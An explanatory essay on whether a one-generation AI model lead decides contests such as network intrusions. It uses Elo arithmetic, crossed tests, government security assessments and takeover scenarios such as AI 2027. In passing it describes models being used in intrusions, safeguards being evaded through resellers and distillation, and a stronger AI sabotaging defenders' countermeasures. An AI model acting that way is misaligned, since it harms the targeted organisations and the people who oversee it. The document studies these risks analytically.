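# How Much a One-Generation AI Capability Gap Decides Adversarial Contests

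## What a one-generation gap means and how to test whether it decides a contest

In an adversarial contest, one side's gain is mostly the other's loss. Examples include an intruder attacking a defended network, two negotiators dividing a sum of money, and two players in a chess game. AI models now do much of the work in contests like these, sometimes on both sides. Because the leading developers release new models every few months, the two sides often use models of different ages.

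In late November 2026, a hospital's security team might run an AI agent, meaning a model that can issue commands and act on the results without a person approving each step. The agent uses GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released around the start of September, while the people trying to break in use GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) places the newer model among the top two on a broad index of AI ability. If the attackers get in and steal patient records, the newer model isn't necessarily the reason. They might have succeeded with the older one, and the hospital might have lost the records even if it had upgraded in time.

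Much of the evidence on such cases comes from computer security. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an outsider can use, an exploit is a working attack that uses it, and a patch is the fix that removes it. Anyone who reads a patch can work out where the flaw was, and users stay exposed until they install it. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible to outsiders and users having it installed. Researchers safely measure attacking skill with capture-the-flag events (CTFs), competitions in which players break into prepared systems to retrieve hidden strings of text. In the attack-and-defence form, players also protect their own systems. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for attack and defence exercises.

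It also matters who can use which model. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers that training produces), so no company can cut off a user who misuses it. Unreleased models are those a developer uses internally or shares with selected partners. The frontier means the most capable models at a given date, and the public frontier excludes unreleased models.

### Generation, gap and lag

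A generation is one major release step by a leading developer, which in 2025 and 2026 has typically meant a few months of progress. Some steps are announced as major, as in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, which presents the model as "a new generation of intelligence". Others, such as Anthropic's move from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, are large but look like minor updates. The capability gap is the difference in measured ability between the two models in a contest, in points on some scale. The lag is the same difference in time, measured as the number of months since the frontier first reached the weaker model's current level.

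These three measures can give very different results, as the Epoch Capabilities Index shows, though people treat them as interchangeable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, builds the index by combining scores on 41 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into a single scale. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluation, reports that the scale is fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

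Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model with the frontier on every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average gap of 8 points and an average lag of about four months. Epoch describes the 8 points as similar to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. OpenAI made four other numbered releases in the eight and a half months between those two models, so an 8-point gap is several generations by the definition above.

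Part of the mismatch comes from how Epoch AI counts months. It treats the trailing model as level with an older frontier model once the trailing model scores higher in at least 5% of resampled estimates, a lenient rule that gives a gap of four months. Requiring a higher central score gives six months. Dividing the 8-point gap by the frontier's pace, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year since September 2024, gives nearly seven. All three methods are defensible, but anyone who takes "four months behind" to mean one release step is probably underestimating the gap.

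Release steps also vary a great deal among themselves, as Epoch's scores and release dates show.

| Release step | Days between releases | Change in index points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 73 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 70 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 42 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | 57 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 77 | 2.4 |

Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are so close that their uncertainty ranges overlap almost entirely. A contest between them would be between near equals, even though their version numbers differ.

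The measured gap also depends on the index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on Epoch's scale, against 162 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the two models tie at 61 on a general index, though Astra scores 2 points higher on the firm's coding index. A general score can also hide uneven abilities. In Lee's breakdown, Astra sets a record of 170 in mathematics but trails Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. A hospital choosing a model to guard its network should probably give more weight to the software engineering score.

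The measured gap between two models can change even on a single index. In the data Epoch AI published in October 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored about 144 and GPT-5 scored 150. In the September 2026 data, o3 scores 147. The gap halved, although neither model had changed, because Epoch re-estimated the scale as more results came in.

### What a gap in points does to a test score

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. Each model gets an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and the expected score is

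score = σ(α(C − D)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and α sets its steepness for that benchmark. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

Because of the S-shape, the same gap in ability can produce a large score difference on one test and a small one on another. Suppose the gap is 0.8 in the curve's input. If the older model scores 50%, the newer one scores 69%. If the older one scores 95%, the newer one scores about 98%, and if the older one scores 2%, the newer one scores about 4%. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test whose questions all have similar difficulty is very sensitive to differences in ability near that level and barely sensitive elsewhere. Epoch AI gives a real example from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, where GPT-5 nano scores 8% and GPT-5 mini, about 3 index points higher, scores 19%.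 OpenAI reports 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, which leaves almost no room to measure improvement in later models.

Ho and colleagues use one number for a model's abilities for simplicity, though they concede that one number cannot really capture them. A larger limitation for contests is that D is the difficulty of a fixed test, while an opponent can adapt.

### What a rating lead is worth against an opponent

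Put an opponent where the test was and the formula becomes, in essence, the one chess uses. An Elo rating is a number for each player, and the difference between two ratings predicts how the players will fare against each other. With D now standing for the stronger player's lead in rating points, the expected result is

P = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

MetroWest Chess, an American club, publishes the same formula. A lead of 100 points gives 1/(1 + 0.562), or about 64%, a lead of 200 points gives about 76%, and a lead of 400 points gives about 91%. The table from FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, has the same figures for the first two leads and 92% for 400 points. P is an expected score, with a draw counting as half a point, so in a contest without draws it is the chance of winning.

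A lead of 100 points, then, makes a player the clear favourite and still loses more than one game in three. By the same formula, a player needs a lead of roughly 510 points for an expected score of 95%. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* explains that even with a lead of 500 or 600 points, the stronger player should expect to give up at least a draw in ten or twenty games.

We can't work out from the index how many Elo points a one-generation gap is worth. Its steepness α comes from each benchmark's own results, and there is no reason to expect the same value for a live opponent in a different activity. Measuring the gap in Elo requires playing matches in that activity.

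### Why the rules matter as much as the rating

If one side wins 64% of single games and there are no draws, it wins 78% of best-of-seven matches, because luck matters less over more games. Repetition helps the stronger side when both sides must win the same number of games.

Security contests are rarely settled by a single encounter. If an attacker succeeds in 10% of tries, the defender wins nine encounters out of ten and looks far superior. But if the attacker makes ten independent tries, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. So the attacker, though weaker in any single encounter, gets in at least once about 65% of the time.

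The same arithmetic shows how spending more can make up for a one-generation gap. If the defender upgrades and cuts the attacker's success rate to 5% per try, the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is only 40%. An attacker who can pay for twenty tries is back at 64%. Careful experiments therefore fix both the number of attempts each side gets and the token budget, which is the amount of text a model may process on one attempt.

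The attacker's chances may be lower than this calculation suggests, for two reasons. First, the tries may not be independent. If 10% means that one network in ten has a flaw this model can find, then ten tries against any of the other nine will all fail. Second, a live defender may notice the third attempt and block the attacker before the fourth.

The arithmetic can also favor the defender, because breaking in usually takes several stages and the attacker has to pass all of them. An attacker with a 56% chance at each of four stages succeeds about 10% of the time. Modest gains in ability compound across stages, so a newer model that passes each one 67% of the time doubles the total to 20%, and at least one of ten independent tries then succeeds 89% of the time. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) reviews nine arguments for an advantage to attackers and nine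 for defenders, including both "Attackers Only Need One Success" and "Attackers must penetrate all defenses." Both are true, and the rules of a given contest determine which matters more.

### Three comparisons and the crossed test

Most evidence comparing newer and older models comes from static tests, in which both models get the same tasks and no opponent reacts to them. For example, OpenAI reported at launch that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such tests are cheap to run and repeatable, and they establish that a capability gap exists, but they don't show what happens when an opponent responds. They can also mislead about ordinary work, where there is no opponent. Hong's team at Epoch gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own staff, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that top Epoch's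 index.

In a live contest, attacker and defender act at the same time and respond to each other. Running one with a new attacker and an old defender reproduces the hospital's situation, but on its own it proves little about whether the capability gap decides the outcome. If the attacker wins 70% of the time, the newer model may be responsible, or the network may be easy to break into.

Live contests between evenly matched models provide the missing baseline, because any lopsided result must come from the set-up, meaning the rules, the budgets and the state of the network. But they cannot show what effect a capability gap would have.

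A crossed test runs older and newer attackers against older and newer defenders in every combination. The invented figures below give the attacker's win rate on two networks.

| Pairing | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| New attacker, old defender | 70% | 70% |
| New attacker, new defender | 65% | 40% |
| Old attacker, old defender | 65% | 40% |
| Old attacker, new defender | 60% | 15% |

Running only the top row would not distinguish these networks. On network A the attacker is the favourite whichever models the two sides hold, but on network B the attacker usually wins with a newer model and usually loses without one. A gap should be said to decide a contest when removing it changes the winner, as it does on network B. The winner here is the side that wins more than half of many repeated runs. Only the crossed test answers the question directly, because the other designs don't run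 the same contest both with and without the gap.

By this standard, a gap can matter without deciding a contest. Raising the success rate on network A by five percentage points would give a criminal group fifty extra break-ins if it attacked a thousand such hospitals.

Both matched pairings are useful because there are two ways to remove a gap, upgrading the defender or downgrading the attacker, and they may give different results. If attackers win 60% of contests when both sides use the old model and 35% when both use the new one, progress has shifted the balance towards defence, apart from any lead one side holds. Lohn reviews the separate question of how progress shifts this balance and concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer.

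Even in a crossed test, equal conditions are hard to define when models differ in price and speed. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra needed a third of the tokens of GPT-5.6 Sol on its coding index, at 2.5 times the price per token, so an equal token budget and an equal dollar budget are different experiments. Speed hardly affects a static score, but it could matter a lot against an opponent that is also acting. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra finished an OSWorld task in about 40 minutes, while Sol took 75. The test also needs enough runs. With twenty runs of a pairing, the margin of error on a win rate near one half is about 22 percentage points either way, too wide to distinguish a 100-point Elo lead from no lead. A hundred runs reduce it to about 10.

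## The case that the newer model wins

On 1 December 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, told organisations to reassess their risks. It did so because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a hardened simulated network on every test run that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the model just before them, never had. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) gives some official support to the older idea that a small lead in AI can settle a conflict. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the forecasting scenario *AI 2027* have all argued for versions of this idea. Their combined reasoning is as follows.

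1. On hard tasks, success goes from almost never to almost always within one release step, so a small capability gap can separate failure from success.
2. An attacker needs one way in, while a defender has to close all of them.
3. AI attacks run at a speed and scale that defences built for people can't match.
4. The leader's models speed up the leader's own research, so the lead compounds.
5. Developers keep their best models unreleased, so defenders can't prepare for what they haven't seen.

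So the side with the newer model should usually win, even when it is only one generation ahead.

Premises 2 and 3 favour attackers, whichever side has the newer model, so they support the conclusion when the attacker has upgraded and weaken it when the defender has. If most contests were like network A, where the attacker is the favourite in every pairing, both premises would look right but the conclusion would be false.

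### Months of lead, or years

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says a project has a decisive strategic advantage when its lead is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". He argues that whether any project gets one depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to far beyond it. If that takes days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second starts, but if it takes decades, several projects can make the transition at the same time. A few months' head start can therefore be decisive, but only because the leader reaches superintelligence in that time while its rival is still near human level. That gap is far larger than the one between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

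In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) also measures the lead in months and the resulting gap in years, since he expects automated researchers to produce "many years of AI advances in mere months". He thinks even a lead of months in superintelligence could be overwhelming, according to AI Law Wiki's summary of the essay. He compares this to the Gulf War, in which the winning side's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, according to *AGI as National Security*, a set of notes on the essay. In a retrospective, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach found the essay's forecasts with dates attached more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. The claim about military advantage depends on superintelligence, which nobody has built yet.

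*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the scenario that comes closest to the gaps that exist today. Its fictional American leader, OpenBrain, starts 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals. By August 2027, American officials are asking whether "a six-month AI lead is enough to render an opponent blind and defenseless", and Chinese leaders conclude that "small differences in AI capabilities today mean critical gaps in military capability tomorrow". Six months is two or three releases at the recent pace of Claude Opus. Both quotations express the fears of fictional characters, at a point when AI is already doing most of the research. Co-author Eli Lifland said on AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that this detail makes any particular claim less likely to be true.

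The NCSC makes no claim about decisive advantage. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC calls the test result "a significant step up in cyber capability" but not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". The months in the NCSC's statement refer to how quickly the ability will spread. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that ran the test, has reported that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months, so the NCSC expects comparable ability in open models during 2027. The statement supports the first and third premises, but the rest of the case needs other evidence.

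### A small step can separate failure from success

The S-shaped curve that links ability to test scores doesn't by itself produce a jump from 2% to 98%. That jump takes a change of about 7.8 in the curve's input, nearly ten times the 0.8 that moves a model from 50% to 69%. Something else has to make the curve steeper, most likely the length of an intrusion, because gains compound across its stages. With twenty stages, a model that passes each stage 80% of the time finishes about 1% of its runs, and one that passes each stage 98% of the time finishes 67%. However, this requires the newer model to cut its failure rate at each stage from 20% to 2%, which is a large improvement for one release.

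A jump can also happen when a task depends on a single skill that most models lack. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy that works on cyber security for the US government, compared 18 American and Chinese models as attackers. On a program with a planted flaw, models from both countries scored near the maximum. Only Anthropic's frontier models spotted a real, previously unknown flaw in a large software library, and only Claude Mythos 5 understood it well enough to exploit it. Mythos was also the only model to complete an intrusion into a live test network from outside without a stolen login.

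This shows that thresholds exist, but not that a one-generation gap decides a contest. Mythos scored 80 on the firm's index and the runner-up, Grok-4.5, scored 49, which is a large gap. Three other models also gained full control of the network in easier conditions. The AISI result is better evidence because GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are one generation apart, but it covers only one network.

Booz Allen also found the best reason to doubt that the model is what matters. An attack harness is software that connects a model to tools, memory and feedback so the model can stay on task and recover from mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5 scored only 13 without a harness, but the firm reports that Claude Sonnet rivalled Mythos with one. If fairly simple engineering can close that gap, an attacker with a previous-generation model may not be behind at all.

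Someone who accepts the premise can answer that the leader can build a harness too, and that Sonnet with a harness matched Mythos without one. They can add that Booz Allen expects most models to manage a full intrusion within six months of its August test, which leaves plenty of time for whoever gets there first. Researchers could test the premise by giving several successive models the same harness and budget against many different networks. If success rose gradually over four or five releases, with no sudden jump on most of the networks, the premise would be wrong.

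### One way in

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports an argument for this premise from Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture. It is better than the familiar argument that a building has many doors and a burglar needs only one. Chismon starts from a maxim by Halvar Flake, a security researcher: "All offensive problems are technical problems, and all defensive problems are political problems." An exploit either works or it doesn't, which gives an automated system the clear signal it needs to keep trying. Defence has no such signal. An attacker loses very little when an attack fails, but a bad patch can take down the remote-access system that a company's staff depend on, so a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

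This account is awkward for the wider argument because it attributes the defender's difficulty mainly to something other than a shortage of intelligence. A hospital that upgraded to GPT-6.2 Astra would still need someone to decide whether to restart the patient records system during the working day.

Defenders have advantages of their own, though. They know their networks, can often read the source code, and can close a hole with one patch for everyone who installs it. AISI and the NCSC, in AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, describe how organisations can use AI to harden systems, detect intruders and automate the response, and so "retain a defender advantage". *AI 2027* contains an example of defence working. After China steals OpenBrain's model, the American president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, the leading Chinese developer. The United States has the better AI, but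 the attacks do no serious immediate damage because China has cut its main computing site off from outside networks.

Few organisations can cut themselves off like that, and a hospital certainly can't, because it has to exchange records and test results with others. The NCSC's advice is a partial version of the same defence, which is to take anything off the internet that doesn't need to be there and to watch and patch the rest. That might be enough. If each new model found fewer ways into a well-kept network than the one before, because defenders had closed the holes that earlier models found, then "all of them" would be a finite and shrinking number.

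### Speed and scale

There is evidence for this premise from real attacks, and it changed during the autumn of 2026. In September, Martin reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) gave the same picture on 3 November and quoted a June warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance about AI's effect on cyber operations: "The timeline is not years, it is months." Three weeks later, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that, according to the NCSC, AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September and AI was making attackers faster, more persistent and cheaper to run.

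But the attackers weren't using the newest models. The NCSC attributed the fall in costs largely to widely available hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to commercial models. It added that none of the weaknesses were new. Those attackers won because their targets were slow enough for a model several months behind the frontier to exploit.

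Extra speed gives a newer model an advantage only where the older one would have been too slow. If an organisation takes a week to install a patch, an attacker who can build an exploit within a day of its release will beat it, and so will one whose newer model needs only an hour. The NCSC now wants internet-facing systems patched "within hours (rather than days)", and for organisations that manage it, the difference between a day and an hour could start to matter.

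Those who hold the premise that the newer model wins can argue that the trend supports them. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) calls it highly likely that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors, and Chismon doesn't think automated defence is ready to be relied on. The UK government is still building an automated defence called Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. If such a system ran an older model and kept out attackers with newer ones, the premise would fail, because the real problem would have been human slowness rather than the age of the model.

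### A lead that compounds

"The lead compounds" can mean that the lag in months grows, or that a constant lag covers more and more progress. *AI 2027* shows how different these are. It uses a research multiplier, the number of weeks a company would need without AI to match one week of its algorithmic progress with AI. Algorithmic progress means better training methods, which the paper counts as about half of all AI progress.

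In early 2026 OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5, so a six-month lag equals about nine months of unaided progress. By August 2027 DeepCent, helped by the stolen model, is only two months behind. But OpenBrain's multiplier has risen from 10 in June to 25, so those two months equal between 20 and 50 months of unaided progress, at least double the earlier gap. DeepCent's own multiplier is 10, so OpenBrain then gains 15 months of unaided progress on it every month.

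Only this premise turns a gap of months into one of years, so the older argument depends on it heavily. The scenario also contains the best reason to doubt it. OpenBrain's 200,000 copies of a superhuman coding model speed up its research only fourfold, because experiments still need computing power and extra coding brings diminishing returns. According to the scenario, faster research also reaches its natural limits sooner. If ordinary research would run out of improvements after five years, research at 100 times the speed would run out in about 18 days. The leader would then stop improving while its rivals caught up. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, made a related objection, that the scenario lets the leader race ahead while everyone else's defences stand still.

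People who think a lead compounds answer that the leader needs to be ahead only briefly, provided it uses the time to do something its rivals can't undo. That is possible, but the argument then depends less on the size of the lead than on what a leader could accomplish in a few weeks. The claim that leads compound is easier to test. If the leading developers' models did more and more of their research while the gap to their followers, in points, stayed flat for a year or so, the lead would not be compounding.

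### Models that defenders haven't seen

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2, partly because it is dangerous and partly to use it for research. Only the team that built it, the company's leadership and security staff, a few dozen American officials, and the Chinese spies inside the company know what it can do. Britain's AI safety institute had been promised access to new models before deployment, but OpenBrain takes "deployment" to mean release to outside customers. Rival companies don't sell anything close to OpenBrain's January model until July, so a defender who prepared for the best model on sale would be preparing for one that was about six months old. The NCSC expressed the same concern in an earlier assessment that looked ahead to 2027, judging that keeping pace with frontier AI "will almost certainly be critical" to resilience.

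Secrecy can also help defenders, however. Most criminals can't use a secret model either, and its developer can share it with the people who maintain important software before anyone else gets it. Other models may also soon match it. According to a commentary for RUSI, the British defence think tank, Claude Mythos belongs to "a capability class that is likely to diffuse". The commentary cites OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber and progress reported by the Chinese security company 360. But neither secrecy nor the spread of similar models would help defenders much against a state that builds or steals such a model, because the damage could happen before the ability spreads.

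The case for the newer model depends mostly on whether defenders need to have seen a model to stop it. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. Martin reports that in most of these cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. Changing those passwords would have stopped them, even if defenders knew nothing about the model. By contrast, Booz Allen reports that the model in July's break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, discovered new vulnerabilities itself. The more future intrusions resemble that one, the more an unreleased model is worth to an attacker.

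## The case that one generation rarely settles a contest

In the autumn of 2026, attackers using cheap, older models broke into organisations that were slow to patch. A well-maintained network may stop the newest model as well as the older one. If so, a one-generation gap decides only the contests between these extremes, and some people think there are few of those. Some argue that a defender's other advantages outweigh one generation of AI. Others accept that a lead matters but say it provides time rather than victory, so the result depends on how people use that time.

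### What defenders have besides a model

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Joshua Saxe (2026) argues that defenders far outnumber attackers and own far more GPUs, the chips that run AI models. Defenders also control the software under attack, so they can use AI to find and fix flaws before release. Saxe, a security researcher, was arguing against restricting access to powerful models, but his reasons also apply to a capability gap between models.

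Lohn explains why defenders' extra computing power could offset a weaker model. Defenders can install as much as they can afford on their own networks, while an intruder has to run its model on the victim's machines or exchange data with an outside server, and either can reveal the intrusion. An attacker with the better model may therefore have to use a smaller one once inside. Lohn also notes that a smarter model can lose to a faster one when speed matters or to a cheaper one when volume matters, and that it gains nothing on a task that is easy for both.

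But most of these advantages belong to defenders as a group. The hospital doesn't write its own software, owns few GPUs, and benefits from its suppliers' checks only after it installs the checked software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that there are no standard methods for checking the quality of AI tools. This makes the tools hard to adopt in critical sectors that need reliability, while attackers face no such constraint. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that defenders can also lose access altogether because of price, missing infrastructure or another government's export decision.

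Saxe's answer is to make the best closed models widely available and monitor them for abuse. He argues that attackers are unlikely to rely on monitored models, so defenders would get most of the benefit. This would give defenders access, at least in countries that the developers serve, but the hospital still couldn't tell whether the tool was safe to run.

Outnumbering attackers helps defenders less than it appears to. According to *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), AI agents can probe thousands of targets at almost no additional cost, so a few attackers can cover many defenders. The paper proposes that defenders respond by running attacking agents against their own systems to learn which flaws an intruder would use first, a remedy that still fits Saxe's argument quite well.

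Saxe also thinks a better model helps attackers less than people assume. He argues that a skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organisation, as shown by penetration tests, in which hired experts attack their client's systems. Such attackers have little left to gain from a better model, while defenders, who are losing, have a lot to gain. In July he added that AI tools for tricking people had been available for years without transforming crime.

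But skilled teams are scarce. If one of them could always have broken into the hospital, the hospital was safe mainly because those teams spent their time on other targets. Chris Meserole makes this point about small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government in *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), his testimony to a US congressional subcommittee. Such targets may not have been worth a skilled attacker's effort, and automation changes that. The rise in attacks since September fits Meserole's account better than Saxe's calmer view. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the newest model rarely decides a contest, since those attackers weren't using it.

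### Doing more without doing better

Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cybersecurity policy at Georgia Tech, thinks that attack depends on deception and defence on detection, and that AI models are good at detecting and poor at deceiving. In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (2026), he expects the defender's advantage to grow with the stakes, because large organisations have more data for a defending model to learn from and attacking important targets takes more deception. He writes that "efficiency does not equal effectiveness", and if he is right, a newer model lets an attacker hit more targets but seldom one that was previously out of reach.

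He tests this on several incidents. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude against about 30 targets. AI did 80 to 90% of the work, but the group succeeded in only a small number of cases. It used mostly known tools that a well-equipped defender can recognise. In a breach that came to light in February 2026, a small group used Claude and ChatGPT to steal 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government, guiding the models with more than 1,000 prompts. A month earlier, hackers working without AI had taken more than 15 times as much from the same government.

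These incidents involved models that are now several generations old. Maschmeyer attributes their failures to limits built into large language models, which he says struggle to produce original attacks. The Hugging Face break-in three months later and GPT-6 Astra's record on AISI's network both count against that explanation. The point about deception may still hold, because an intruder that can break in may be unable to hide from a defender who is looking for it. That needs a test with a live opponent.

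Maschmeyer adds that attackers may still win where patching is slow, and that a side without AI will be at a disadvantage against a side that has it. His theory therefore allows a large gap to matter. A hospital using GPT-6 Astra against an attacker with GPT-6.2 Astra is in a much better position than a hospital with no AI.

### The other side improves too

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) argues that the scenario is inconsistent because medicine cures cancer and ageing by 2029 while everyone else's defences do not improve. He reasons that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings.

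His view of computer security is similar. If only the attacker has a superhuman bug finder, they will find plenty of bugs. Once similar tools are openly available, developers will run them on every code change and find the bugs before release. He expects flaws to survive where it is hard to specify what the software should do, and in parts that nobody considers worth securing. He thinks neither is true of the systems that keep people alive. He admits that he is more optimistic than most security experts.

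Buterin wants people who face a superhuman persuader to have an AI working for them that is only slightly less capable. The defence doesn't have to be perfect, because a high chance that an attack would partly fail might be enough to deter it.

This case depends on the second-strongest AI being close behind and on the defender's side. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, doubts both in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). He imagines the leading companies absorbing or crushing their competitors before the crisis. He also fears that defenders six months behind would lose during very fast progress, since a stronger AI might think of a strategy they had missed or sabotage their countermeasures. In the discussion below his post, the researcher Tom Davidson replied that a six-month delay "seems fine" because large-scale physical infrastructure takes years to build, for the attacker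 too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, objected that defensive tools don't arrive first in practice; for example, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before chatbots started causing it.

Yudkowsky's example is a good one because people could have built the missing defence but didn't have enough reason to. But Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree less about a one-generation gap than their dispute suggests. Buterin concedes that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead. Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier (one or two releases at the recent pace) and at least one of them had a trustworthy AI, but he thinks this is unlikely.

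### A lead as time to prepare

Suppose a new model can take over a hospital's network without help. For a while, only its developer and perhaps a few partners can use it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls the time before models this capable become widely available an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). During this time, people know what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

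Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why the buffer exists and why it ends. They write a model's performance as

p = f(i),

where i is the money spent on computing power for training and f improves every year as chips and methods get better. The improvement has two consequences. A given level of performance gets cheaper, which they call the access effect. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test, and by 2021 it cost $5. At the same time, a given budget buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. The biggest spenders therefore stay ahead and meet each new capability first, and everyone else reaches it later.

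Toner argues that trying to keep a fixed capability away from criminals forever is hopeless, because the capability keeps getting cheaper. She would rather use the time before they get it to prepare. Her examples, which she offers as illustrations rather than expert advice, include helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, building new defensive tools with the best models, and planning the recovery from a major attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed the general aim of reducing the harm that results when a given capability spreads to a given extent.

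Toner suggests that developers could lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release, and researchers could do so by predicting dangerous capabilities earlier. Meserole's testimony offers some encouragement on prediction. In early 2025 researchers forecast that the best score on a software engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% in a year. The leading models reached about 80% by early 2026 and Claude Mythos later scored 93%, so the skill that caused alarm was roughly on trend. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have an interest in the less alarming interpretation. A smooth trend in software engineering scores also doesn't rule out a sudden jump in complete intrusions, like the one AISI later found.

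How long the hospital's buffer lasts depends on the attacker. Against criminals who use open-weight models, it has four to six months by AISI's estimate of the lag, which is not long for an organisation that must test every change to its records system. Against anyone who can buy access to GPT-6.2 Astra and get around its safeguards, the buffer ended on release day. The hospital can prepare for those attackers only before release, which is why Anthropic and OpenAI give trusted defenders early or special access to their cyber capabilities.

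The buffer can also shrink without warning. Toner worries that a new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. The attack harness that brought Claude Sonnet's performance close to that of Mythos in Booz Allen's tests looks like an example. Meserole points to distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger one's outputs, copying its abilities without its safeguards.

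Some people answer that the newer model is the defence, since GPT-6 could protect against attacks by GPT-5. Toner thinks this partly works in some cases. Pilz and colleagues are a little more hopeful and note that a leader with more computing power can also run more copies. However, they acknowledge that in zero-sum competition a small advantage can bring outsized rewards. In automated trading, a slightly faster firm takes the profit immediately, so its slower rival does not have months to adapt.

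### What happens when both sides invest more

Both sides usually get better tools over time, and Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, work out who benefits. Suppose a hospital's software contains N unknown flaws. The attacker finds A of them, and the defender finds D and fixes them. If both search at random, the share of flaws still open is (N − D)/N, so the attacker can expect to hold

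S = A × (N − D)/N

usable flaws, with A and D never exceeding N. Take 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the attacker holds 9 that the defender has missed. If each finds 50, the attacker holds 25. At 90 each the number is back to 9, and at 100 it is zero. Equal growth helps the attacker at first and the defender later, because the defender eventually runs out of flaws to miss. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions, where a defender with enough troops can leave no weak point along the front.

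They treat better discovery tools as extra effort for both sides, but the same formula can show what happens when only one side upgrades. Suppose, for illustration, that a newer model finds 25% more flaws than an older one. The table gives the attacker's expected number of usable flaws at an early stage, when the older model finds 20 of the 100 flaws, and at a late stage, when it finds 80.

| Pairing | Early stage | Late stage |
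|---|---|---|
| New attacker, old defender | 20 | 20 |
| New attacker, new defender | 19 | 0 |
| Old attacker, old defender | 16 | 16 |
| Old attacker, new defender | 15 | 0 |

If one flaw is enough to get in, the gap doesn't change the outcome at the early stage, because the attacker has at least 15 flaws in every pairing. At the late stage, the outcome depends only on the defender's model. Downgrading the attacker still leaves 16 open flaws, while upgrading the defender leaves none.

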